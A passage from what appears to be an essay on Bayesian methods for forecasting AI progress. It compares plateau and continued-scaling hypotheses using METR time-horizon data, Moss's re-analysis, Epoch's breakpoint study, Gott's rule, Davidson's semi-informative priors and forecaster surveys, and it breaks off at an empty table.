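$$L_{P1} = e^{-ht}L_C + \int_0^t h\,e^{-hs}L_s\,ds$$

The first term covers the cases where the plateau has not started yet, in which P1 and C make identical predictions. The second covers plateaus that have already started, and it cannot be negative. Therefore *L*_*P1* is at least *e*^(−*ht*)*L*_*C*, and

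$$\frac{L_C}{L_{P1}} \le e^{ht}$$

For *h* = 0.3 and one year, the limit is 1.35 for any data from that year, even exact measurements of uninterrupted growth. With a single reading with noise of σ = 0.5, the factor is about 1.27, because a plateau that started in November or December would look almost the same as no plateau.

| Hazard per year | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
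|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |

One doubling takes four months and counts against P0 by a factor of 7.4. The same four months count against P1, at a hazard of 0.3 per year, by a factor of at most 1.11, and reaching 7.4 would take 6.7 years of uninterrupted growth. On-trend data is therefore strong evidence against a plateau now but weak evidence against one later. Someone who says "not yet, but soon" should lose very little confidence each year the trend continues, because their hypothesis allows for growth before the plateau. This holds whether or not they are also stubborn.

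Flat data would have a much larger effect. If the horizon did not grow at all in 2027, a reading at the end of the year would favour P1 over C by a factor of nearly 50, even with the 1% allowance for worthless readings. Evidence for a plateau could arrive within months, much faster than comparable evidence for continued scaling.

With the constant hazard, P1 no longer guarantees a plateau by the end of 2028. The chance that none has started by then is *e*^(−0.6), or 55%. C and P1 remain different models of growth, because C allows no plateau in the period. The probability that the trend lasts through 2028 is C's initial probability plus 55% of P1's. Under the original even spread, the limits would be 1.2 after four months and 2 after one year.

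METR's series begins in 2019, and seven years of growth can yield a Bayes factor of up to 8.2 against a plateau hazard of 0.3 per year, but only 2.0 against a hazard of 0.1. The record is therefore decent evidence against the view that growth had a large chance of ending each year, but it provides little evidence about a plateau that was always unlikely in any given year.

A prediction is easier to test when it has a date. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It bases this on reinforcement learning taking up a sizable fraction of computing budgets by then, which presumably leaves less room to increase it quickly. This outcome belongs to the catch-all because it is a slowdown, not a plateau, but fast growth through the end of 2027 would count heavily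 against the prediction.

### A Bayesian re-analysis of METR's data

Real hypotheses have more unknowns than C and P0. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's task results, with GPT-5.2 as the latest model. The analysis uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The probability that AI *i* succeeds at task *j* is

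$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the AI's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong AIs from weak ones. Moss let the average difficulty rise with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, and gave each task a random deviation from that average. METR's method does not model such deviations. They were large. A task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length is about as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times longer.

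Ability then follows one of four curves over release dates, again with a random deviation for each AI: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, the straight line means exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). The quadratic means faster-than-exponential growth, and the power law allows growth that is faster or slower than exponential.

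To compare the fits, Moss used a leave-one-out predictive score. The model predicts each observation after learning from the others, and the score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to what actually happened. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, and Moss regards the fits as equally good. The forecasts are another matter. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon passes one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals. (Moss takes 125 years as a possible threshold for an AI that automates coding.)

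| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| With ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The first three shapes roughly agree on when a month-long horizon arrives, about two to three years after the last reading Moss used, but they diverge on longer horizons. The curve with a ceiling disagrees with all three on both, so the choice of shape matters even for fairly short forecasts.

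Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and the posterior distribution of that date hardly moved from its prior. The data gave every plausible date about the same likelihood, so the Bayes factor between any two of them was close to 1. The resulting date therefore reflected the prior almost entirely and would not have been a finding from the data.

The data rules out slower-than-exponential growth only within the power-law model, where the estimated exponent supports exponential or faster growth. An S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, still fits well because it can run nearly straight through the existing data and bend afterwards, whereas the power law can only bend steadily over the whole record.

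The near-equal scores may also be less informative than they look. Standard software for this score leaves out one task result at a time. If Moss did the same, the model could use an AI's other results to estimate its ability almost regardless of the trend. Leaving out whole AIs, or all the later ones, would be a harder test of the four shapes. Moss also treated the human times as exact, which makes the intervals too narrow. AI coding tools chose the priors, and Moss did not check how sensitive the results were to them. The central claim still seems right, because a line and a gently bending curve are hard to tell apart over a short record with any score.

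### Replies from METR's side

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full range best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the longer series. The scores differed by about 3 points at most, so adding the older models did not separate the shapes any better. The longer series also has a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss thinks the recent data are the better basis for a forecast. That is reasonable if something really changed in 2024, but it leaves a shorter record for distinguishing the curves.

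The other dispute concerned 80% horizons, which Moss defines in two ways. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks, some of which are unusually hard. In Moss's model the two horizons are equal at 50% success, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter by a factor of roughly ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the marginal horizon is 0.8 minutes and the typical horizon is 21 minutes, while METR reported about 15. Moss concluded that METR had reported something like the typical horizon and so overstated what AIs can do reliably.

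The METR researcher disagreed, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones, which makes its method closer to the marginal definition. For the last model in the series, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave 110 minutes under the typical definition and 5 minutes under the marginal one. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was properly marginal either.

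A statistician who works with METR accepted the marginal definition and reported that a separate Bayesian model using it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The difference probably comes from how the models treat guessed human times. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had finished them. Where both a guess and a measurement existed, the statistician recalled hearing that only 60% of guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's model treats the error in those guesses as variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon.

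These replies make the claim that METR's 80% horizons are too long by a factor of ten look weak. The claim also hardly affects the choice between C and P0, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. Even in Moss's tables, moving from the typical to the marginal definition delays the 125-year crossing by only ten months for the quadratic and twenty for the straight line.

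### The change of slope in 2024

None of Moss's four shapes can have a sudden change of slope. Epoch AI tested for one in its April study of acceleration, using a method closer to what a forecaster does. It fitted each of its eight curves to the early part of a series, up to January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the error on later observations. It repeated this after adding each later observation in turn. Epoch chose errors over the next six months as its main measure before running the comparison.

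Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best result on three of the four measures. To test this result, Epoch dropped single observations, or stretches covering a tenth of the data, and reran the comparison. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best. Several smoothly accelerating curves met this threshold, so Epoch found strong evidence of faster progress but could not determine the exact rate. Epoch describes the procedure as approximate, not a formal test.

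The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted the data best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, which is unlike the work developers have recently trained them for. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in it.

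Epoch chose its curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived, and refitting them cannot remove the benefit of hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line for a kind of model that did not yet exist. The study shows that a break describes the record well, but not that anyone could have predicted it. P1's supporters and opponents disagree about whether the next break can be predicted.

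The newest evidence suggests a second change of slope, around October 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's study of Anthropic found this change in the test scores of every model the company had built, including three internal ones better than any public model. Zvi grants that the public models alone also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but not once the internal models are included. A jump and a change of slope predict nearly the same scores at first, but their predictions diverge over time, so a few later models can distinguish them. Outsiders without the internal scores have to wait longer for that evidence.

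The slope changed twice in about two years, which makes C less believable because C assumes a constant rate of growth. But both changes were upward, so they support the catch-all hypothesis, which includes faster-than-exponential growth, more than they support P0 or P1.

### Priors inside a hypothesis

The factor of 7.4 for C against P0 required no prior apart from a view about the measurement error, because each of those hypotheses predicts one number. A hypothesis with an unknown ceiling predicts a range, so its likelihood depends on the weights somebody chose for the possible ceilings, just as the likelihood for the old seed depended on the weights chosen for its unknown sprouting rate.

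Suppose that growth has visibly stopped and the dispute is about where. Under P0, the level is the starting horizon. Under the rival hypothesis, it is an unknown ceiling, equally likely to be anywhere from zero to *W* doublings above the start. Suppose also that METR measures a level one doubling above the start, with σ = 0.5. The likelihood of that reading is 0.108 under P0 and averages about 0.98/*W* under the rival, provided *W* is at least 3. The Bayes factor for the unknown ceiling over P0 is therefore about 9/*W*.

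If the highest ceiling considered is 3 doublings up, or eight times the starting horizon, the reading favours the unknown ceiling by a factor of 3. At 9 doublings, or 512 times, it favours neither hypothesis. At 30 doublings, or about a billion times, it favours P0 by a factor of more than 3. The reading is the same in all three cases, and the estimate of the ceiling, if there is one, is nearly the same, at about one doubling above the start, give or take half a doubling. The width *W* hardly affects that estimate, but the Bayes factor changes in direct proportion to *W*.

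The reading lies two standard errors above P0's prediction, so a conventional significance test would reject P0 at the 5% level, but a Bayesian with a wide prior on the ceiling would become more confident in P0. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley problem, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley. The conflict grows as measurement becomes more precise. With σ = 0.05, *W* = 9 and a reading that is again two standard errors above P0's prediction, the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of P0.

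The arithmetic is correct. Spreading the prior for the ceiling over 30 doublings implies that the ceiling is almost certainly enormous, so a level just above the start is unlikely under that prior. The mistake is to treat a very wide prior as neutral. Letting *W* go to infinity in order to assume nothing guarantees that P0 wins against any finite reading.

The width also affects comparisons with C, but differently. Suppose that under the ceiling hypothesis the horizon grows on trend until it reaches the ceiling, and that it has just grown on trend for a year. If the possible ceilings are spread evenly up to 4 doublings above the start, that year favours C by a factor of about 2.5. If they are spread up to 40 doublings, the factor is only 1.06, because nearly all the ceilings are still far away and the ceiling hypothesis predicts almost the same growth for that year as C.

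The ceiling in Moss's fourth curve probably raises the same issue. That curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, but the data can hardly rule out a ceiling above a month, because a curve with a very high ceiling would so far have looked like the straight line. Much of the pessimism may therefore come from the prior on the ceiling. Using the single best-fitting ceiling, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani did, avoids having to choose a width for that prior, but it gives the hypothesis credit for a value that nobody specified in advance.

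Someone who expects a plateau can give a range of ceilings and reasons for it, such as limits on chips or training data. If they don't, the analyst can report the Bayes factor for several widths. A conclusion that holds at both *W* = 3 and *W* = 30 is more credible than one based on a single number computed at the software's default width.

### Bayes factors and predictive scores

The likelihood of a series of readings is a product of one-step predictions:

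$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n|H) = P(y_1|H)\,P(y_2|y_1,H)\cdots P(y_n|y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},H)$$

A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict every data point, each from the data before it. The first prediction relies on the prior alone, and later ones rely on it less and less. Cross-validation first fits each model to some of the data and then scores only its predictions of later or held-out data, which removes most of the prior's influence.

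In the unknown ceiling example, forecasters with *W* = 3 and *W* = 30 give the first reading likelihoods that differ by a factor of ten. After that reading, both expect the level to be about one doubling above the start, and their predictions for every further reading are practically the same. Cross-validation would therefore score the two hypotheses as equally good, although the Bayes factor between them stays at ten however many readings follow.

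Moss's gap of 6 points compares estimates of how well each fitted model would predict similar new observations, and the gap has its own sampling error. It is easily confused with the logarithm of a Bayes factor. If it were one, the factor would be about 400, and most people would say that the data distinguished the curves. Because it isn't, it doesn't justify multiplying a prior ratio by 400. A gap near zero also doesn't mean that the Bayes factor is near 1, as the two widths for the ceiling show.

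What a score tests also depends on which data the analyst holds out. Nguyen and Fithian held out families of related tasks to check their success curves, and their model doesn't use release dates. Better scores on that check are therefore evidence about how human time relates to difficulty, but not about whether the trend will continue. Epoch's expanding window tests the trend directly, but it scores only the size of each error, not the confidence of the prediction. A curve that missed by one doubling with a wide error bar gets the same score as one that missed by one doubling with a very narrow error bar, even though their likelihoods would be very different.

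One part of Epoch's study does approximate a Bayes factor. Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes each extra parameter, to decide whether a series needs a breakpoint. With 20 readings, each extra parameter has to improve the likelihood by a factor of √20, about 4.5, to offset its penalty. This penalty corresponds to a default prior about as informative as a single reading. That prior is a sensible convention, but a forecaster with definite views about when slopes change might not share it.

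Predictive scores are more useful than Bayes factors to someone who needs a curve for the next six months and has no strong views about its parameters. But they cannot replace the Bayes factor in the formula for the posterior ratio. To compute that factor, each side has to write down its priors over dates, hazards and ceilings, and accept that its opponents may get a different result from the same data.

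## Where the competing priors come from

If continued scaling (C) and a plateau that has already begun (P0) are the only possibilities, a Bayes factor of 7.4 in favor of C raises the probability of C to 88% for a forecaster who started at even odds, but only to 43% for one who started at odds of one to ten. Forecasters can't get these starting odds from METR's chart, so they take them from general rules for reasoning under ignorance, the record of other technologies, limits on resources, or a theory of how AI progress works. Each of these sources still leaves the forecaster with choices to make.

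### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule for predicting how long something will last when its age is all anyone knows. He assumed that the observer arrives at a random moment in the thing's life, so the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has run for *T* years will run for at least *t* more if that fraction is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*), so

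$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Gott had tried the idea on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The idea implied an even chance that between a quarter and three quarters of the Wall's lifetime had passed, and so that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

To apply the rule to AI, a forecaster has to decide when the trend began. GPT-2, the oldest model in METR's series, came out in February 2019. At the start of December 2026 the trend is about 7.8 years old, so its chance of lasting three more years is 7.8/10.8, or about 0.72. But the faster growth that C extrapolates began only around April 2024, and counting from then gives 2.65/5.65, or about 0.47. If the rate changed again in October 2025, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, the present rate is little more than a year old and its chance is below 0.3.

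All three calculations are correct, but the first concerns rapid growth since 2019, whatever its rate, while the others concern growth at one particular rate. C specifies a doubling every four months, so 2024 is a better starting year for it than 2019. A forecaster who sees the recent speed-up as one phase of a longer trend could still prefer 2019, and the rule gives no reason to reject her choice.

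The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to start measuring a trend once it has become impressive, and forecasters know much more about AI than the trend's age. Gott's formula also matches a particular prior, although it seems to need none. A forecaster gets the same formula by assuming a constant plateau hazard, treating every hazard from zero upwards as equally likely at the outset, and updating on *T* years without a plateau.

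### Indifference and the cube factory

The usual argument for an even spread is the principle of indifference, which tells a forecaster to give equal probability to possibilities when she has no reason to favour any of them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the principle can give conflicting answers, depending on which quantity the probability is spread over. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. An even spread over edge lengths gives 1/2. An even spread over face areas, which go up to 4 cm², gives 1/4, because a cube with an edge of at most 1 cm has a face of at most 1 cm². An even spread over volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, gives 1/8.

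The same problem arises with growth rates. Suppose a forecaster is sure only that the time horizon will keep doubling, with a doubling time between 2 and 12 months. She wants the probability that the doubling time is four months or less.

| Quantity with an even spread | Range | Fast enough if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months per doubling | 2 to 12 | at most 4 | 20% |
| Doublings per year | 1 to 6 | at least 3 | 60% |
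| Growth factor per year | 2 to 64 | at least 8 | 90% |

The rows describe the same rates of growth in different units, and nothing about AI favours one row over another.

As a partial fix, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing a prior that stays the same when the units change. For a doubling time, this means spreading probability evenly over its logarithm, so that 2 to 4 months is as likely as 4 to 8. The probability is then 39% whether the forecaster works in months per doubling or doublings per year, but applying the same method to the yearly growth factor gives 60%. She must also still choose the range. If the slowest doubling time she considers is 24 months, the 39% falls to 28%.

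Giving hypotheses equal weight produces different priors depending on how the forecaster groups them. If C, P0 and a plateau that begins later (P1) each get equal weight, the prior ratio of C to P0 is 1. If the forecaster instead gives even odds to "growth continues" and "growth stops", then splits the second equally between P0 and P1, the ratio is 2.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) used the record of past research to make a prior over the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) less arbitrary. The report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, was written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began at a conference at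 Dartmouth, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI had not arrived.

The method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. In the simplest version, which comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, every *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is then 1/(*n* + 2). Research had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was about 20%. Gott's rule gives about the same result, because it puts the chance of no AGI in those 16 years at 64/(64 + 16), or 80%.

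Davidson rejects this version because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those figures assume that each trial lasts one year. The chance of success within ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, so the result depends on how the problem is described, as in the cube factory example.

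The remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, from outside evidence. A second setting, the number of virtual successes, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures bring it down to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is then 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is

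$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ trials}) = \frac{k}{N+n+k-1}$$

The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the end of 2026, assuming no system yet counts as AGI.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

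Under Laplace's rule, 64 years without AGI lower its yearly probability from 1/2 to 1/66. The same 64 years lower a first-year probability of 1/300 only to 1/364, so a forecaster who thought from the start that AGI would be hard learns little from its absence. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief, held before any research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

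To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compares AGI with several reference classes, or groups of similar past cases. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/76. A median like this can easily be too short, because efforts that never succeed have no completion time to include. Other classes suggest lower values. Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, but calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

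Davidson defines a trial as a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. Under the third definition, a year contains about 160 trials if computing power grows fivefold and none if it doesn't grow. The central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Davidson gives each a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for AGI being impossible, which gives an overall probability of about 8%. Other plausible settings give probabilities from 1% to 18%.

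Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method sympathetically but points out that it depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, and therefore on a subjective choice of reference classes. This criticism is fair, though Davidson makes much the same point and invites readers to enter their own numbers. The paper also mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

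The method is now mainly of historical interest, because it leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. The omission probably now makes them too low. With calendar-year trials, the years from 2021 to 2026 count only as six more failures, so the 4% falls to 3%, even though time horizons grew from seconds to at least 16 hours in that period. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for further updating, and it would be a mistake to use it as a current forecast.

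### Limits on compute, power, data and capital

A forecaster can also work out when developers will run short of something they need. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute, the computing power used to train a leading model, has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and the researchers directed and checked the work.) Growth at that speed has to end eventually, but to set a prior for P1, a forecaster needs a date for when it will end.

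The first limit is capital. In an invented example, the largest training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year. Growth can continue for 4.2 years if investors will pay at most $100 billion for a run, or 6.3 years if they will pay $1 trillion. A tenfold disagreement about the limit therefore moves the date by only about two years, which is the main attraction of this kind of prior. But a tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date just as much. If the largest run already costs $10 billion, the $100 billion limit is only 2.1 years away, near the end of the period that C covers. METR noted in August 2025 that keeping up the existing pace already required investment that might be unsustainable.

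Developers can expand the electricity supply, but they can add only so many generators and grid connections each year. The forecaster therefore has to estimate a maximum rate of construction. Reaching that rate would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it.

Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text some time between 2026 and 2032. Suppose a forecaster spreads the date evenly over those seven years and thinks that progress stops when the text runs out. She then excludes 2026, because the growth METR reported in November makes a stop that year unlikely. Two of the six remaining years fall before the end of 2028, so she gives a plateau by then a probability of 2/6, or 33%. If she also thinks there is an even chance that developers can replace the missing text with data generated by AI systems, the probability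 falls to 17%. Sarma and colleagues call that replacement an open question, so the estimated date alone doesn't determine the probability of a plateau.

Capability can keep growing even under a firm limit on computing power, because algorithms improve too. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute. If a developer doubles its computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. If each source contributes half of the current growth in the time horizon and computing power stops growing, the doubling time goes from four months to eight. Someone who expects that should put the probability on the catch-all, not on P1.

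Some people expect a plateau for reasons other than shortages. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that thinks present systems lack something essential, such as a model of the world or an understanding of causes, which more computing power can't provide. The opposing camp sees no principled reason why the regular gains from scaling should stop at any particular size. Neither argument implies a date, so a forecaster who accepts one of them still has to choose a hazard rate.

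### The prior for faster-than-exponential growth

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's time horizons and gave a 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

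A critic who writes as titotal objected to this choice. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. An exponential with the same first doubling time grows about a thousandfold in those 45 months. The original model also treated the 10% cut in each successive doubling time as certain, although much of the forecast depended on it. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's record. They fit almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

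In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past and accepted several corrections. Under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the corrections together moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the mistakes that titotal had found accounted for nine months of the shift. The forecasters still kept faster-than-exponential growth as a possibility, and said they should have given it a probability above 45%.

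They offer two main arguments. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, which exponential growth can never reach with a finite amount of effective compute. Second, they think very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do thousand-year tasks probably needs few new skills for two-thousand-year ones, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones may require new specialised knowledge.

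These are reasonable arguments that growth will exceed an exponential at some point, but they don't show when. From a horizon of 16 hours, C reaches only about half a year of human work by the end of 2028. If the horizon starts growing faster than exponentially once it reaches tasks of a year or more, C can hold for its whole period and the argument from infinity can still be right. That argument is also about growth relative to effective compute. If limits on money or power slow the growth of effective compute, the horizon could grow faster than exponentially with respect to compute while its growth slows over calendar time.

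METR's data can't settle how much weight to give faster-than-exponential growth, since Moss's re-analysis found that the data hardly changed the prior for the date at which such a curve reaches infinity. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another user of the *AI 2027* code reports setting the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. People who know the same model and measurements therefore give the hypothesis probabilities ranging from almost zero to more than 45%.

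### How far apart the forecasts are

Published dates often refer to different events.

| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | high-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | high-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | about 2033 |
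| *AI 2027* model after corrections | superhuman coder | November 2029 |

The figures for the surveys and for Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter forecasts, come from Sarma and colleagues. High-level machine intelligence means, roughly, that machines outperform people at every task. Some of the 69-year gap between the forecasts for that and for full automation may come from the wording of the questions, rather than from the time the economy would need to catch up. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, which makes its target narrower and easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues think that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

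Some surveys ask everyone the same precise question. One from 2025 asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The first group's odds were about ten times the second group's.

In a pilot study published by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This was defined as effective compute rising as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, so the experts' odds were 2.9 times as high.

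Participants then answered again, supposing that AI systems had already beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median became 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. If both groups had used the same Bayes factor, their odds would still have differed by a factor of 2.9, but the gap shrank to a factor of 1.2. The medians imply a Bayes factor of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and hardly more than 1 for the experts, so the groups disagreed about how to interpret the evidence as well as about the starting odds. These factors are only rough, because medians from 18 people don't have to obey Bayes' rule.

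The disagreement about the consequences for society looked more like a difference in priors. Both groups in the study estimated the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so the experts' odds were more than 40 times higher. When both groups assumed that the acceleration had happened, their estimates rose by similar proportions, and the gap remained.

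Few long-range forecasts about AGI have resolved, so track records offer little help in choosing between the groups. The disagreement between the groups does not by itself show that a forecaster should adopt a set of priors covering all of their views.

### Recovering a prior from a published forecast

All these forecasts are posteriors, because the people who made them had already seen years of AI progress. Someone who wants to use one as a prior for particular evidence first has to remove the effect of that evidence:

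$$\text{prior ratio} = \frac{\text{posterior ratio}}{\text{Bayes factor}}$$

Suppose two forecasters announce in May 2027 that C is three times as probable as P0. Their numbers agree only because one has already counted a new reading that shows a full doubling and the other hasn't looked at it yet. The reading has a Bayes factor of 7.4, so the first forecaster's prior ratio was 3/7.4, or about 0.4. The second forecaster's prior ratio is 3, and her posterior ratio will be about 22 once she counts the reading.

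This division has to use the forecaster's own Bayes factor. If the first forecaster assumed the larger measurement error of 0.69 doublings, his factor was 2.9 and his prior ratio was about 1. Published forecasts rarely give a Bayes factor or even list the evidence, so the prior can usually be recovered only as a range. Not knowing the factor matters much less for C against P1, because four months of growth on trend changes that ratio by at most 11% at a hazard of 0.3 per year. The published ratio is therefore close to the ratio before those months.

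A median date is harder to use because different models can give the same one. In the earlier example of an AI passing a test, equal weights on a fast and a slow model gave a median of 2038, but so does a single model with a 6% chance every year. To recover a prior ratio from a date, an analyst needs to know when the forecaster expects the event under each hypothesis.

A forecaster who doesn't remove the evidence already in a prior will count it twice. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and 2033 in early 2026, and much of that change presumably reflects the progress in between. A forecaster who starts from 2033 and then moves the date earlier because models improved so much after 2020 counts those improvements again. Gott's rule allows a similar mistake. Counting from 2019, it gives odds of 2.6 to 1 that the trend lasts three more years. Multiplying those odds by 8.2, the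 largest Bayes factor that seven years of growth can provide against a plateau hazard of 0.3, would raise the probability from 72% to 96%, but both numbers come from the same run of growth.

A forecaster can count the AI record twice without noticing if her reference class already includes it. Suppose she studies earlier technologies and finds that three trends ended over a total of ten years of observation, a hazard of 0.3 per year. That gives a trend a 41% chance of surviving three more years. She then adds AI's 7.8 years without a plateau to the class, which lowers the hazard to 3/17.8, or about 0.17, and raises the chance to 60%. This is a sensible estimate, but it already includes the AI record. If she treats it as a prior and adds the same 7.8 years again, the hazard falls to 0.12 and the chance rises to 70%.

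She can avoid this by leaving AI out of the class, or by keeping it in and not updating on those years again. Leaving out only METR's series is not enough if the class still contains the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the two measures largely record the same progress.

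## Comparing hypotheses when only bounds on the prior ratio are agreed

Forecasters who avoid counting the AI record twice can still start from very different prior ratios of continued scaling (C) to its rivals, but they may agree that some ratios are too extreme. Suppose a sceptic thinks C is a quarter as probable as a rival hypothesis, an enthusiast thinks it is three times as probable, and both accept that a reasonable prior ratio lies between 1/4 and 3. These bounds are invented, and all the calculations with them are illustrations. The statistical methods come from work unrelated to AI.

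### The interval rule

If the prior ratio lies between *a* and *b*, and the Bayes factor lies between *l* and *u*, then

$$la \;\le\; \text{posterior ratio} \;\le\; ub$$

All four numbers are positive, so multiplying the two lower bounds gives the smallest product and multiplying the two upper bounds gives the largest. If the whole interval lies above 1, the first hypothesis is more probable than the second under every admissible prior, and if it all lies below 1, the first is less probable under every admissible prior. If the interval contains 1, the bounds don't settle which hypothesis is more probable, because the answer depends on which admissible numbers a forecaster picks.

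The table applies the rule to the Bayes factors already calculated for a plateau that has begun (P0) and a plateau that begins later (P1), with prior ratios from 1/4 to 3.

| Comparison | Bayes factor | Posterior ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
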